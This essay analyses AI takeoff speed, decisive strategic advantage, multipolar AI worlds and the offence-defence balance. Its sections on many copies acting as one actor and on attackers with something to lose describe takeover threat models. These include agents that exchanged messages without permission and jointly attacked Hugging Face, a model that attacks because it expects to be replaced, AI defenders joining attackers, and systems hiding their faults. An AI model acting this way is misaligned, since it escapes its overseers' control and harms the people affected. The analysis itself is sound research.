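In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later identified the mistake of treating a lead in ideas and a lead in time as the same thing. He compares two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind pushes both cars equally and supplies 90 per cent of the acceleration, the distance still grows slightly, but the second car is soon much less than three seconds behind. The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use.

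The size of a leader's advantage depends on what causes the acceleration. At today's pace, a developer with a four-month head start is four months of progress ahead. Suppose that developers make ten years of progress, at today's pace, in one year. If each developer speeds up through its own work, and the rival reaches every stage four months after the leader, the leader gets 40 months of progress ahead. If public discoveries cause all of the acceleration, both developers speed up at the same moment. The leader then stays only four months of progress ahead, and the rival reaches the leader's current position in 12 days.

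Kokotajlo concluded that the more widely progress is spread, the less likely it is that anyone gets a decisive strategic advantage. But he thought a company that did 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably still get one. He also agreed with a commenter that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which may not speed up as much as research does. He was puzzled by the poor fit between his corrected model and history, in which power has become more concentrated over time and rapid takeovers have been common.

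METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to Anthropic's own models rather than to public discoveries. Other leading companies have similar models and can probably get a similar boost some weeks or months later. They would then stay about as far behind in time, while the gap in ability widened. Another commenter on the review, however, expected developers to pursue different abilities, so a company could be far ahead in one field and behind in another.

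### Whether the leader has time to attack

In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider how likely one superintelligence is to end up alone in control, which they call the polarity problem. They examine whether a head start is long enough for the leading AI system to disable its rivals. In their basic model, the first sufficiently powerful system tries to disable every potential rival, and the second tries to finish its defences before that happens.

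Call the length of the takeoff T, the second system's lag L, the time needed to prepare an attack A, and the time needed to prepare a defence D. The first system can attack at time T + A. The second starts later, so its defences are ready at time L + T + D. There is a single winner if

T + A < L + T + D

Both systems' takeoffs last equally long, so T cancels, leaving A < L + D. In this model, the length of the takeoff doesn't affect the number of winners.

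The answer then depends only on the other three quantities. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show that someone who expects the lag to last months, and attack and defence to take days, should put the chance of a single winner at 92 per cent or more. If an attack instead takes about twice as long as the lag and ten times as long as a defence, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent.

Takeoff speed affects the outcome through the lag. Suppose that an attack takes two months to prepare and a defence takes one. With a lag of four months, the defender needs five months in total, so the attacker finishes first and there is one winner. With a lag of 12 days, the defender needs about six weeks and finishes first. These are the two lags from the tenfold acceleration above, so the same fast takeoff can produce one winner if the acceleration is private or several if it is shared.

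Bostrom thinks the shape of the takeoff matters as well. In his example, a project has a six-month lead. Its system takes nine months to go from human level to the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to become a strong superintelligence. It gets there three months before its rival's system drives most of its own improvement. This gap in ability makes no difference in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, where an attack succeeds if it comes before the defence is ready, however capable each side is. They accept that the result would change if greater ability made an attack more likely to succeed. Bostrom seems right that the shape matters, since a superintelligence would presumably also need less time to plan.

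More competitors make a single winner less likely, because an attacker has to beat all of them. If it has an independent 80 per cent chance of beating each of five rivals, it beats all five only 33 per cent of the time. A system that doesn't know whether it is in the lead also has more reason to defend than to attack, because a failed attack leaves it in a world with rivals, while neglecting its defences might mean permanent defeat.

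The model is less informative about whether several powers would last, because it covers a single round of decisions and assumes that a finished defence works permanently. Real defences need constant repair, so a world with five powers just after takeoff could still end up with one.

### How close the developers are

The research group Epoch AI ranks models on its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. But between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

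The lead changed between companies less often than between models. OpenAI led for over six months with two models in a row, o1-mini for 96 days and then o1 for 98. Some of the later changes were within the index's margin of error. Still, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all led since the start of 2024, and none has stayed in the lead for close to the year that GPT-4 did.

The contest between countries is much less even. According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

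Open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from the average of three months that Epoch AI found for January 2023 to October 2025. The four-month figure favors open models, because it counts one as having caught up once it is not clearly worse than an earlier leader. Requiring an open model to score strictly higher raises the lag to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, and Epoch AI estimates that the leading score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, which would suggest a lag of nearly seven months.

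The next table converts these leads into the time the same progress would take at today's pace, assuming each lag stays the same in calendar time while everyone speeds up.

| Lead | In clock time | Worth if progress is twice as fast | Worth if progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical leading model over the next leader | 7 weeks | 14 weeks | 16 months |
| Closed models over open-weight models | 4 months | 8 months | 3 years 4 months |
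| American models over Chinese models | 7 months | 14 months | 5 years 10 months |

At ten times today's pace, a four-month lead would equal about 47 points on the index. A developer four months behind might therefore face a wider gap than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, the best models of early 2023 and spring 2026, which differ by about 33 points. This is an upper estimate, because any discoveries the developers share would narrow the gap.

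Computing power is harder to copy than ideas. A few American companies, chiefly Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI, own the largest clusters. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the best models, rent much of their computing power from suppliers that include competitors. That limits how far either could get ahead alone, at least while its suppliers can refuse it more chips.

Public rankings also miss models that companies haven't released. Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and rivals then take four months to match it, the real lag is seven months. Withholding models also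 slows rivals who learn by studying released products. A company that stopped releasing its best models could lengthen its lead without improving its research.

### Mergers, treaties and copying

Governments could change the number of competitors faster than research does. If Washington merged the leading American laboratories into one programme, its nearest rival would probably be Chinese. The leader's advantage over its nearest rival would then be about seven months instead of a few weeks. A secret programme would also publish less for others to use.

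A state has strong reasons to want such a lead. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI can do most jobs, the amount of AI work a country can run will matter to its economy much as its labour force does today. AI could also make new weapons possible, such as advanced drone swarms, that give one side military dominance.

Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major power could plausibly pull ahead in technology and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that a company need not fight its government, because small groups often gain control of large ones. He pictured a company using AI-assisted lobbying and activism to take over the state, usually after its own AI systems had taken over the company. If that is possible, a government that absorbed a leading laboratory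 might come under the control of the laboratory's staff or its AI systems.

An agreement between states could keep the number of leading powers at two. Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe one such plan in *AI 2040*, a roadmap for delaying superintelligence, which he discussed with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. In their plan, the United States and China are extremely open about their AI research, so that neither feels it has to race. Both countries would have access to most discoveries, and neither could easily build up secret ideas.

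Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain why such a bargain is difficult. They draw on the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why states fight wars when a settlement would leave both sides better off. Two reasons are that each side hides its strength and that neither can trust the other's promises. Openness helps with the first problem but does less for the second, which also weakens the power-sharing promises that MacAskill and Moorhouse propose. For its promises to be credible, the leader would need to lose something valuable by breaking them, such as trade with the weaker side, but a superintelligence that can produce everything it wants may have little use for trade.

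Copying, unlike a merger, adds competitors. How much it helps them depends on whether AI speeds up copying as well as discovery. If rivals still need about four months to reproduce a new method, because they have to hire people, find chips and train their own model, the gap in ability widens as research gets faster. If their AI systems can work out the leader's methods in days, the gap shrinks. Stealing the leader's model weights closes the gap at once, but only until the leader's next model.

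Weaker developers might do better in a coalition than alone, especially if they shared computing power as well as ideas. But they would have to trust one another with the secrets that make each of them valuable. They would also need to start before the leader was too far ahead to catch, when the danger might still seem remote.

### Whether many copies are one actor

Counting companies or countries leaves out the AI systems. A company can run thousands of copies of one model, and whether those copies count as one actor or thousands depends on how they behave.

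METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came to cooperate. About 1,200 separately running agents had found a way to exchange messages without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, who investigated with two METR staff members, writes in a summary with the same title that most of the activity came from one unreleased OpenAI model. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 per cent.

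No person had told the agents to cooperate, and some even gave up on their own tasks to gather information for the others. This is good evidence that copies of a model can act as a group when they can talk to each other. But about 500 agents did not join, and those that did gave several reasons, most often that they wanted to learn how the test was scored. The agents also had similar tasks and conditions, so they shared interests as well as a design. Copies working for opposing companies in a lawsuit, for example, would have conflicting instructions and might behave very differently.

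The inquiry was also narrow. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and nearly all of their data covered a single week. They studied the agents' behavior, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about the company's safeguards.

The number of actors also depends on the danger in question. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with several superintelligences. Suppose, they say, that each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. A single winner would then probably be misaligned, but about a tenth of the systems in a large population would be aligned, and those could speak up for humanity and join coalitions to support it.

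That reasoning holds only if the systems are independent. Fifty systems with separate designs would include at least one aligned system more than 99 per cent of the time. If the fifty are copies of only five models, and all copies of a model are aligned or misaligned together, the chance falls to 41 per cent. With fifty copies of one model, it is 10 per cent, the same as with a single winner. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that a more varied population would make it harder for one system to defeat all the others, but add that variety could also make it harder to align them all by the same method.

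A single winner might not control its own model. OpenAI ran all of the agents in the Hugging Face attack but had not authorised what they did. Similarly, a company with the only powerful model might look from outside like one actor holding decisive power, while copies of the model cooperated for purposes that nobody in the company had chosen.

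## Offence and defence among many aligned systems

Suppose several developers come out of the takeoff with powerful systems. Most have solved alignment, but a few have not, or have sold obedient systems to people who want to do harm. In the earlier example of ten developers, the chance of success was 35 per cent if any one failure was fatal and 93 per cent if the others could contain up to two failures. The calculation doesn't show which of these cases would apply.

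A world with many aligned systems could go wrong in three ways. Unaligned systems could slowly gather money, computers and political influence until they ran everything. A rogue system, or one angry person with a loyal system, could do irreparable damage without gaining much power. Or the aligned systems could fight one another because their owners are enemies. An argument that rules out one of these dangers may not apply to the others.

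### Copying the rival's strategy

In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second, since an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. Mathematicians call this a strategy-stealing argument.

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, borrowed the name for a claim about slow takeovers. If unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people with aligned systems control the other 99 per cent, the people can be divided into 99 groups, each as rich as the unaligned AI. If every group can use any plan that the unaligned AI could use, each should do about as well as it does. Each of the hundred competitors should then end up, on average, with a hundredth of the world's influence,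 so people as a whole should keep 99 per cent.

The difference between the two sides' goals matters less than it seems. A system that wanted to cover the planet in solar panels would first need energy, factories and allies, and so would people who wanted almost anything else. In Christiano's argument, the human groups therefore seek flexible influence, meaning power that they can decide how to use later. They don't need to spy on their rival, because equally capable advisers should think of the same plans. They could do better by joining forces to shut the unaligned AI down.

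According to this argument, a majority is safe if its systems are as capable as the unaligned ones. An alignment tax would erode the majority's advantage, though perhaps slowly. Suppose the majority's resources double every year, while the unaligned 1 per cent multiplies its own by two and a half because it skips the safety work. The unaligned group would hold half of the world's resources after about 21 years. If it multiplied its resources by five every year, it would reach half in about five years.

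### Where copying fails

Christiano calls this an assumption because he thinks it could be false, and he lists about a dozen ways it could fail. Most of them result from differences in how the sides think, what bodies they have, what they want, or what they are willing to destroy.

The most obvious obstacle is difficulty with alignment. If developers can align only their weaker systems, they can't copy a plan that only a stronger system could invent. A similar problem can arise even with a perfectly obedient system, because a cautious owner may approve only steps that he or she understands, and the best plan may take a year to explain. Christiano suggests that owners give broader instructions, such as to acquire influence and keep the owner in charge of it. That might work, but the owner would then have to rely on the system's judgement of what being in charge means.

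People are also vulnerable because they have bodies. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* gives the crude example of an AI that makes the air unbreathable. People would have to spend enormous sums on sealed buildings to stay alive. Copying the attack would be pointless, because the AI doesn't need air. An AI could also get what it wanted by threatening such an attack, and people could not make an equivalent threat. Copying works much better between states, whose populations are equally fragile. States have found it hard to keep new weapons secret, so a country that conquers one neighbour with a new technology should expect the next one to have it too.

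Many people would rather spend their wealth than compete to shape the next thousand years. If half of the aligned majority dropped out for this reason, the unaligned share of the remaining contest would rise only from 1 to 2 per cent. Christiano worries more about people who hand their resources to an unaligned system because it seems wise at the time. If half of the majority did that, the unaligned side would hold about half of all resources.

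The most serious gap in the calculation of shares is that it assumes the competitors are dividing up a world that stays roughly the same size. If one of them starts a war that ruins most of it, people might keep 99 per cent of what remains and still lose most of what they had. The majority could start such a war too, but hardly anyone in it would want to.

### When one attacker is enough

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. Physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough to make one.

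Szilard could hardly have kept the idea secret. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and that would have spread the idea. If the government had closed the physics departments, some of the excluded students would have guessed the reason. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people for possessing the materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the other version, societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

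Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This is the present state of the world, in which governments can't reliably stop a small group from breaking the law, no dependable mechanism solves global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

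An invented example shows how suddenly such a danger could appear. Suppose one person in ten million would destroy civilisation given the chance, or 800 people in a world of 8 billion. If one person in 10,000 has the skill to do it, and skill is unrelated to motive, the expected number of people with both is 0.08. If a new tool gives the skill to one person in a hundred, that number rises to eight, although nobody has become more malicious. A helpful AI system that everyone can use might be such a tool, unless it refused that kind of request.

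Some vulnerabilities disappear when someone invents an affordable protective technology. Where no such technology is possible, Bostrom thinks the world would need much stronger policing and global governance, and that general protection against weapons that are easy to make would require watching everyone in real time. In some cases the surveillance would have to be in place before anyone invented the weapon, when the public would have the least reason to accept it. Partial protection would require less surveillance. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine.

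Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, is unconvinced. In his Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see a data series in which small groups become more destructive over time, whether with guns, germs, planes or hacking. He also warns against basing policy on unlikely extreme cases, which lawyers say make bad law.

Hanson's demand for data is fair. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. But trends are a poor guide to sudden discoveries. Nobody could have predicted the destruction of Hiroshima from figures for bomb damage up to 1944. The thought experiment is only a reason to examine each new technology separately.

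### Defenders who have to follow rules

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, applied this kind of pessimism to AI in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). He doubted that careful people with well-behaved systems could protect everyone else from a careless project. Destroying things is usually easier than protecting them. Nuclear arsenals already exist, so an attacker would only have to get somebody to use them. The well-behaved systems would also be working for people who obey laws, worry about public reaction and hesitate to let a machine act alone.

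*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025) examines how laws would limit defensive AI systems. A defensive system could work for a private security company, but the company is allowed to do little outside its clients' own computers. A police system has wider powers, but it has to wait for a crime and can't cross a border. An army's system can act abroad, but another country may treat what it does as an act of war. The attacker can spread to any computer it manages to break into and hire helpers with stolen money. If it could take over by persuasion alone, without breaking any law, no police system would have the right to stop it. Some owners of defensive systems might even approve, since some people think AI would run society better.

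Defenders benefit from acting legally, in ways such as being able to spend money openly, having public trust and getting help from the authorities. Legal limits on defenders would also loosen quickly once an attack began, since governments take emergency powers in wars and epidemics. The law hinders defenders more before an attack, while a hostile system's preparations look like ordinary business.

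Defensive systems can't fully rely on both close human supervision to keep them safe and faster-than-human thinking to make them effective. A system that waits for approval before blocking an attack gives up much of its speed, and one that doesn't wait needs much better alignment.

Barten and Martin, like Narayanan and Kapoor, recommend many imperfect layers of defence, but they warn that if an attacker can take over by winning in one area, strong defences elsewhere won't prevent it. They conclude that the balance between offence and defence is uncertain, and that a world of many systems might face an existential threat even after people solve alignment technically. In the comments, Seth Herd argued that such defences might delay a takeover by human-level AI for months or years but would fail against a system that could invent and plan at a truly superhuman level.

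### Attackers with something to lose

Imperfect defence can be enough if it makes an attack look not worth the risk. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares a system that might go rogue to an employee who could steal from her company. She weighs how much she likes her job, how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how bad it would be if the police caught her.

As an invented example, suppose a system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continuing to work for its owner at 40. It will attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above 40 per cent. If it dislikes what it would have to do to take over, and this lowers the value of success by 30, the threshold rises to 57 per cent. If it has no such dislike but values its ordinary work at 80, the threshold is 80 per cent. Even defences that stop only three attacks in four would deter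 it in all three cases.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover can leave out this calculation only because it assumes a system with a decisive strategic advantage, which is very unlikely to fail. When many other strong systems exist, a takeover attempt could well fail.

Deterrence works badly on Bostrom's person who would accept any loss, and on a system that has little to lose. Barten and Martin argue that a model which expects its developer to replace it within months may attack on a slim chance of success, because it is sure to lose if it waits. In the numbers above, if carrying on is worth only 5, a 5 per cent chance is enough. One such attack would probably fail, but at least one of a hundred would almost certainly succeed.

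Carlsmith also worries about the defenders. If people rely on powerful AI systems to restrain other powerful AI systems, they lose control if the defenders join the attackers or separately stop taking instructions. Both are more likely if companies train their systems in similar ways. He expects the world to reach what he calls a global vulnerability condition, in which people stay in charge only because AI systems choose not to seize power or because active efforts to restrain them succeed. Some of the defenders could be simpler tools with no long-term aims, such as a program that checks code for hidden back doors. Where defence has the advantage, these weaker systems might hold back stronger ones.

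### How the balance changes with scale

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, found that in simple models, whether a technology favours attackers or defenders depends on how much both sides invest. Growth in investment on both sides helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

One of their examples is a ground invasion. Two small armies face each other along a long border, and the defender can't watch all of it, so the attacker concentrates its soldiers and walks through a gap. As both armies grow, the attacker at first has more soldiers to send through the gaps, but eventually the defender has enough to hold the whole border.

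The other example is software, where an attacker needs a flaw that the defender hasn't found. As a simplification, suppose that a program has ten serious flaws, and that each side finds any given flaw with the same probability p, independently of the other. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is one-half. The table gives the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw. The last column assumes that defenders repair only nine in ten of the flaws they find.

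| Share of flaws each side finds | Attacker has a way in, if defenders repair all they find | Attacker has a way in, if they repair nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% |
| 95% | 39% | 77% |
| 99% | 9% | 68% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 65% |

The middle column follows the pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, in which better tools make things worse for a while and then much better. People living halfway through the change might wrongly conclude that AI favours attackers. In the last column, when both sides find nearly every flaw, the remaining danger comes almost entirely from flaws that defenders know about but haven't repaired, and better AI for finding flaws doesn't fix those.

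The curve also holds only if attackers and defenders put in equal effort. If attackers find 95 per cent of the flaws in the software a small hospital uses, and the hospital and its suppliers find only 5 per cent, a break-in is practically certain. A country could have excellent defences on average and still have thousands of institutions in that position.

Garfinkel and Dafoe had in mind uses of AI that scale up existing abilities, such as searching for more flaws, rather than new kinds of weapon. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* describes AI systems that within a few years invent technologies which would otherwise have arrived in 2050. Its example is a scene from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which self-copying, bee-like machines break windows and slip through cracks in doors to kill the people inside. Nobody has spent anything on defence against such a weapon,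 so defenders would start again from the top of the table.

### The evidence from hacking

This pattern should appear first in software, because AI already does much of the searching for flaws. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in 2026 that the models' ability to carry out hacking tasks on their own was improving faster than the earlier trend. This is good evidence about attack, but a successful break-in on a practice network doesn't show how many of the same flaws the network's owners would have fixed if they had used the same model first.

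Defenders' head start depends on how far attackers' tools trail the best ones. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to nearly seven months, depending on the measure, and the lag on hacking tasks is about the same. Developers can lengthen the head start by giving trusted defenders early access, as Anthropic did when its partners used Claude Mythos Preview to repair software before the public release. If early access lasts three months and open models catch up four to seven months after release, defenders get a head start of seven to ten months.

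That is probably enough time for a large software company to fix its products. It may be too short for the many organisations that run old equipment, because each has to test the fix and schedule downtime to install it. Publishing a fix can also put these organisations at greater risk, since attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

The head start also helps defenders only against attackers who depend on open models. A government with its own frontier laboratory doesn't need them, and neither does a thief with stolen weights. Most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, which Hugging Face's defenders could not have used to prepare.

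### The evidence from biology

The main protection against biological attacks so far has been that an attacker has to make something physical. A randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), tested whether AI removes that obstacle. About 150 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on virus research, some with access to AI models from mid-2025 and the others with only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the central series of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those without, a difference well within chance.

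People with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a lower chance of success to more than double the chance. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI in mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence about smaller effects. It also provides little evidence about people with some training, who start much closer to success and would worry Bostrom more. No similar trial with 2026 models seems to have been published.

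Defence in biology is slow as well. A software company can send a repair to a million computers overnight, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Human bodies also share weaknesses and nobody can redesign them, so spending more on both sides may never bring defenders to the part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve where defence has the advantage. It is more promising to stop attackers from getting materials, or to stop diseases from spreading through the air, because neither requires defenders to know in advance which disease is coming.

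### Wars between obedient systems

Suppose that every system is aligned, in the narrow sense, and that every owner would rather have peace. Two rival countries each have an AI adviser and AI-controlled weapons. Either country would lose 100 units if it suffered a surprise attack and 60 if it struck first, because the victim would hit back. If a country's adviser thinks the other side will attack with probability q, the expected loss from waiting is 100q, so striking first reduces the expected loss only if q is above 60 per cent.

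Suppose a new weapon then lets whoever strikes first destroy most of the other side's forces, and the loss from striking first falls to 20. A side that puts the chance of being attacked at just over 20 per cent now expects to lose less by striking first. An honest adviser whose estimate was 25 per cent would have to report this. The rival's adviser can do the same sum and would raise its own estimate of the danger. Bostrom counts weapons like this as another way for the world to become vulnerable, since leaders with ordinary motives would be enough to cause the disaster.

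A loyal adviser would also look for ways to avoid war, such as asking for inspections or moving weapons to where a first strike couldn't reach them. Alignment helps by removing a conflict of interest, since people have started wars on the advice of generals with careers to protect. But an adviser can't remove the suspicion if the other side has good reasons to hide its capabilities.

Commitments are another danger. In many disputes, the side that first makes an irreversible promise to fight forces the other to give way. A country could make that promise convincing by giving control of its retaliation to a system that nobody can recall. If both countries do this within the same hour, each expecting to be first, they have committed themselves to a war that neither wanted. Human diplomats often move too slowly for this to happen, but two AI advisers that think in seconds could do it before anyone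 had read their reports, unless their owners had forbidden such promises beforehand.

An agreement could prevent both problems if each side trusted it. AI systems might be better than people at making agreements others can trust, since engineers can inspect a system's code and weights but not a president's intentions. Yet to show that its system has no secret instructions, a country would have to reveal how the system works, and its rival could use that to copy or attack it. Nobody can yet reliably read a system's aims from its weights, so progress on alignment would also help with treaties.

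More advantage for attackers doesn't always make such conflicts worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to keep the peace. They do worst at intermediate levels of offensive advantage, where deterrence requires expensive armies and wars are large when they happen. When attackers have a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less damaging. That last result is hard to apply to weapons that kill whole populations, because a quick war could be the worst kind. The more useful warning may be that states become worse off when a strong defensive advantage weakens somewhat.

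### The time it takes to install a defence

Most of the defences in these arguments exist or could exist, but they take time to put in place. If an organisation needs four months to install protection against a new kind of attack, and attackers get the ability six months after defenders do, the organisation finishes two months before it can be attacked. If AI lets attackers copy the best methods in three weeks, the same organisation is exposed for more than three months.

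The leading AI model has lately been overtaken about every seven weeks, so an organisation that takes four months to install its defences finishes after two newer models have overtaken the one they were designed against. If a fast takeoff made the improvement from each leading model to the next ten times larger, the defences might be obsolete before anyone switched them on. Faster AI can cut the time needed to design a defence to almost nothing, but it does much less to speed up parts delivery, staff training or budget votes.

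Attackers also need factories to build swarms of machines, so a fast takeoff might leave both sides waiting for equipment. Hacking, persuasion and hasty promises don't require factories, and defenders are most likely to fall behind in those areas.

People can prepare by installing protection that doesn't depend on knowing the attack in advance. Offline backups help against any intruder, clean indoor air against any airborne disease, and food stores against any interruption to farming. Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration is largely a programme for building such protections early. Between armed states, the equivalents are political, such as a direct line between leaders and a rule that no AI system may launch an attack or make an irreversible threat without human approval. Such a rule is easier to agree on before either side believes that waiting a few minutes for approval would lose it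 a war.

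## How beliefs about takeoff decide where effort goes

Most work on AI safety is useful only at some takeoff speeds. For example, a mathematical theory of safe systems that takes fifteen years to develop would come too late for a takeoff that starts next year. Some measures, such as offline backups and clean indoor air, are worth having however fast AI improves. But most people who want to help have to choose their work based on a guess about the speed, and many don't say what their guess is.

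### Who will do the alignment research

In 2022 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued that takeoff speed changes what work on extinction risk involves. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so companies have little reason to study it and people who already worry about extinction do most of the alignment research. They can work as scientists in other fields do, seeing a problem and trying to solve it.

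In a slow takeoff, weaker AI systems come into wide use before dangerous ones and have similar faults. A bookkeeping system that hides its mistakes costs its owner money, so companies pay engineers to deal with such faults, and those engineers soon outnumber the people worried about extinction. The worried minority does most good by working out which parts of the problem the engineers will neglect. That takes technical skill and predictions about what will be obvious to whom, and when. Shlegeris had come to think that companies would try simple versions of several well-known alignment proposals anyway, such as having two AI systems argue against each other while a person judges, and that the inventors' real contribution was to study how far such methods could go.

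Critics doubted that a slow takeoff would teach so much. Companies fix the faults that customers notice, so a system that has learned to hide its faults sells well and nobody repairs it. The repairs may also teach little, because engineers who patch a thousand faults in a self-driving car one at a time may end up with a good car but no method that works on anything else. Hiring more people also can't speed up some research. If alignment takes eleven years and the takeoff lasts ten, people who start work only when the takeoff begins will finish too late.

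The events of 2026 support much of Shlegeris's prediction. Companies do a great deal of safety work, and Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major laboratories all test their models before release and would be insane not to. The attack on Hugging Face also served as a warning from weaker systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this attack and the speed at which AI had begun to help build its successors convinced him to call for slower progress.

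The prediction fits less well where it separates worried outsiders from an unworried industry, since many people inside the companies are worried, including some of their most senior scientists. But the objection about hidden faults still stands, because the Hugging Face attack was a fault that everyone could see. Xerxes, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, described the remaining problem as being able to test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. If Shlegeris is right about how to choose projects, people worried about extinction should look at this problem first, since customers won't demand a solution.

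People who had prepared for a fast takeoff with one winner had a fairly clear plan. They would persuade the top laboratories to take safety seriously, solve alignment as rigorously as possible, and alert governments without tempting them to seize the technology. They have found it harder to say what to do in a slow takeoff with many winners, where the laboratories become enormous businesses that resist any extra cost and races between them look like the main danger. Rigour in alignment also seems less urgent when developers get several attempts.

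One answer is that alignment research comes first in both worlds, because the size of the alignment tax, the extra time and computing power that safety requires, determines whether many competing companies will accept it. They might all accept 1 per cent more training time, but they won't all accept a hundred times the computing power and three years of tests. Early research could also show which kinds of AI can be made safe while people can still choose between them, which gets much harder once somebody has published the code of a powerful system. This argument seems right for research that lowers the tax, but it is weaker for research that would at best produce a very safe and very expensive system, which only a leader with time to spare would build.

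### Disagreements that speed explains

In 2025 MIRI published *The Problem*, an introduction to its views that describes AI as an extinction threat. Some critics expected most of the same dangers, and one put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35 per cent. But they complained that MIRI wrote as if AI would jump straight past the human level. If systems about as good as human experts exist for several years first, people can study them, use them for alignment research and have them guard stronger systems. One critic thought a three-year period with such systems would make a takeover about a third as likely.

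A defender of MIRI answered by comparing AI development to a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn it down. Everything the keepers learn from the baby dragon has to hold for the adult, and they find out whether it does only when a mistake would be fatal. The defender argued that this is true whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow up, and even if there are a hundred dragons with a hundred owners.

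The critics accepted that the risk never falls to zero, but denied that lessons learned from weaker AI systems would probably fail on stronger ones. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even though it has never been there. They also thought it mattered when AI systems develop bad intentions. If systems start plotting long before they are powerful, developers can study them and train safer ones. If even very capable systems don't plot, they can help train the next generation. The defender is right that a slow takeoff doesn't remove the final step to dangerously powerful systems, but the critics have the better argument about how large that step is. Ten years of observation must be worth something unless systems start plotting at nearly the same time as they become powerful.

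A good way to find out which disagreements depend on takeoff speed is to imagine that both sides expect the same takeoff and see what they would still argue about.

| Disagreement | Would agreeing about speed settle it? |
|---|---|
| Whether people will have years to work with human-level AI before anything stronger arrives | Yes. This is the dispute about speed in other words. |
| Whether governments will see the danger in time | Partly. A slower takeoff allows more accidents, but companies may train systems to hide their faults. |
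| Whether cheap safeguards at a careless company are worth having | Partly. They work best on systems that are not far beyond their makers. |
| How hard alignment is | No. |
| Whether companies can become careful without being forced to | Mostly no. It depends on whether every company would have to change. |
| Who should speak for the field, and how bluntly | No. |

Shlegeris traced much of his own disagreement with MIRI to takeoff speed, and he treated his doubts about its public campaign as separate. But the fourth row is probably the most important. As Shlegeris understands him, Yudkowsky thinks humanity would be doomed even if it had human-level AI and paused for ten years to work on aligning anything stronger. Shlegeris disagrees. Another participant thought Yudkowsky would give noticeably better odds after such a pause but would still bet on failure. Because this scenario assumes a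 ten-year pause, the remaining dispute is about how hard alignment is and whether AI systems can do the difficult parts of it.

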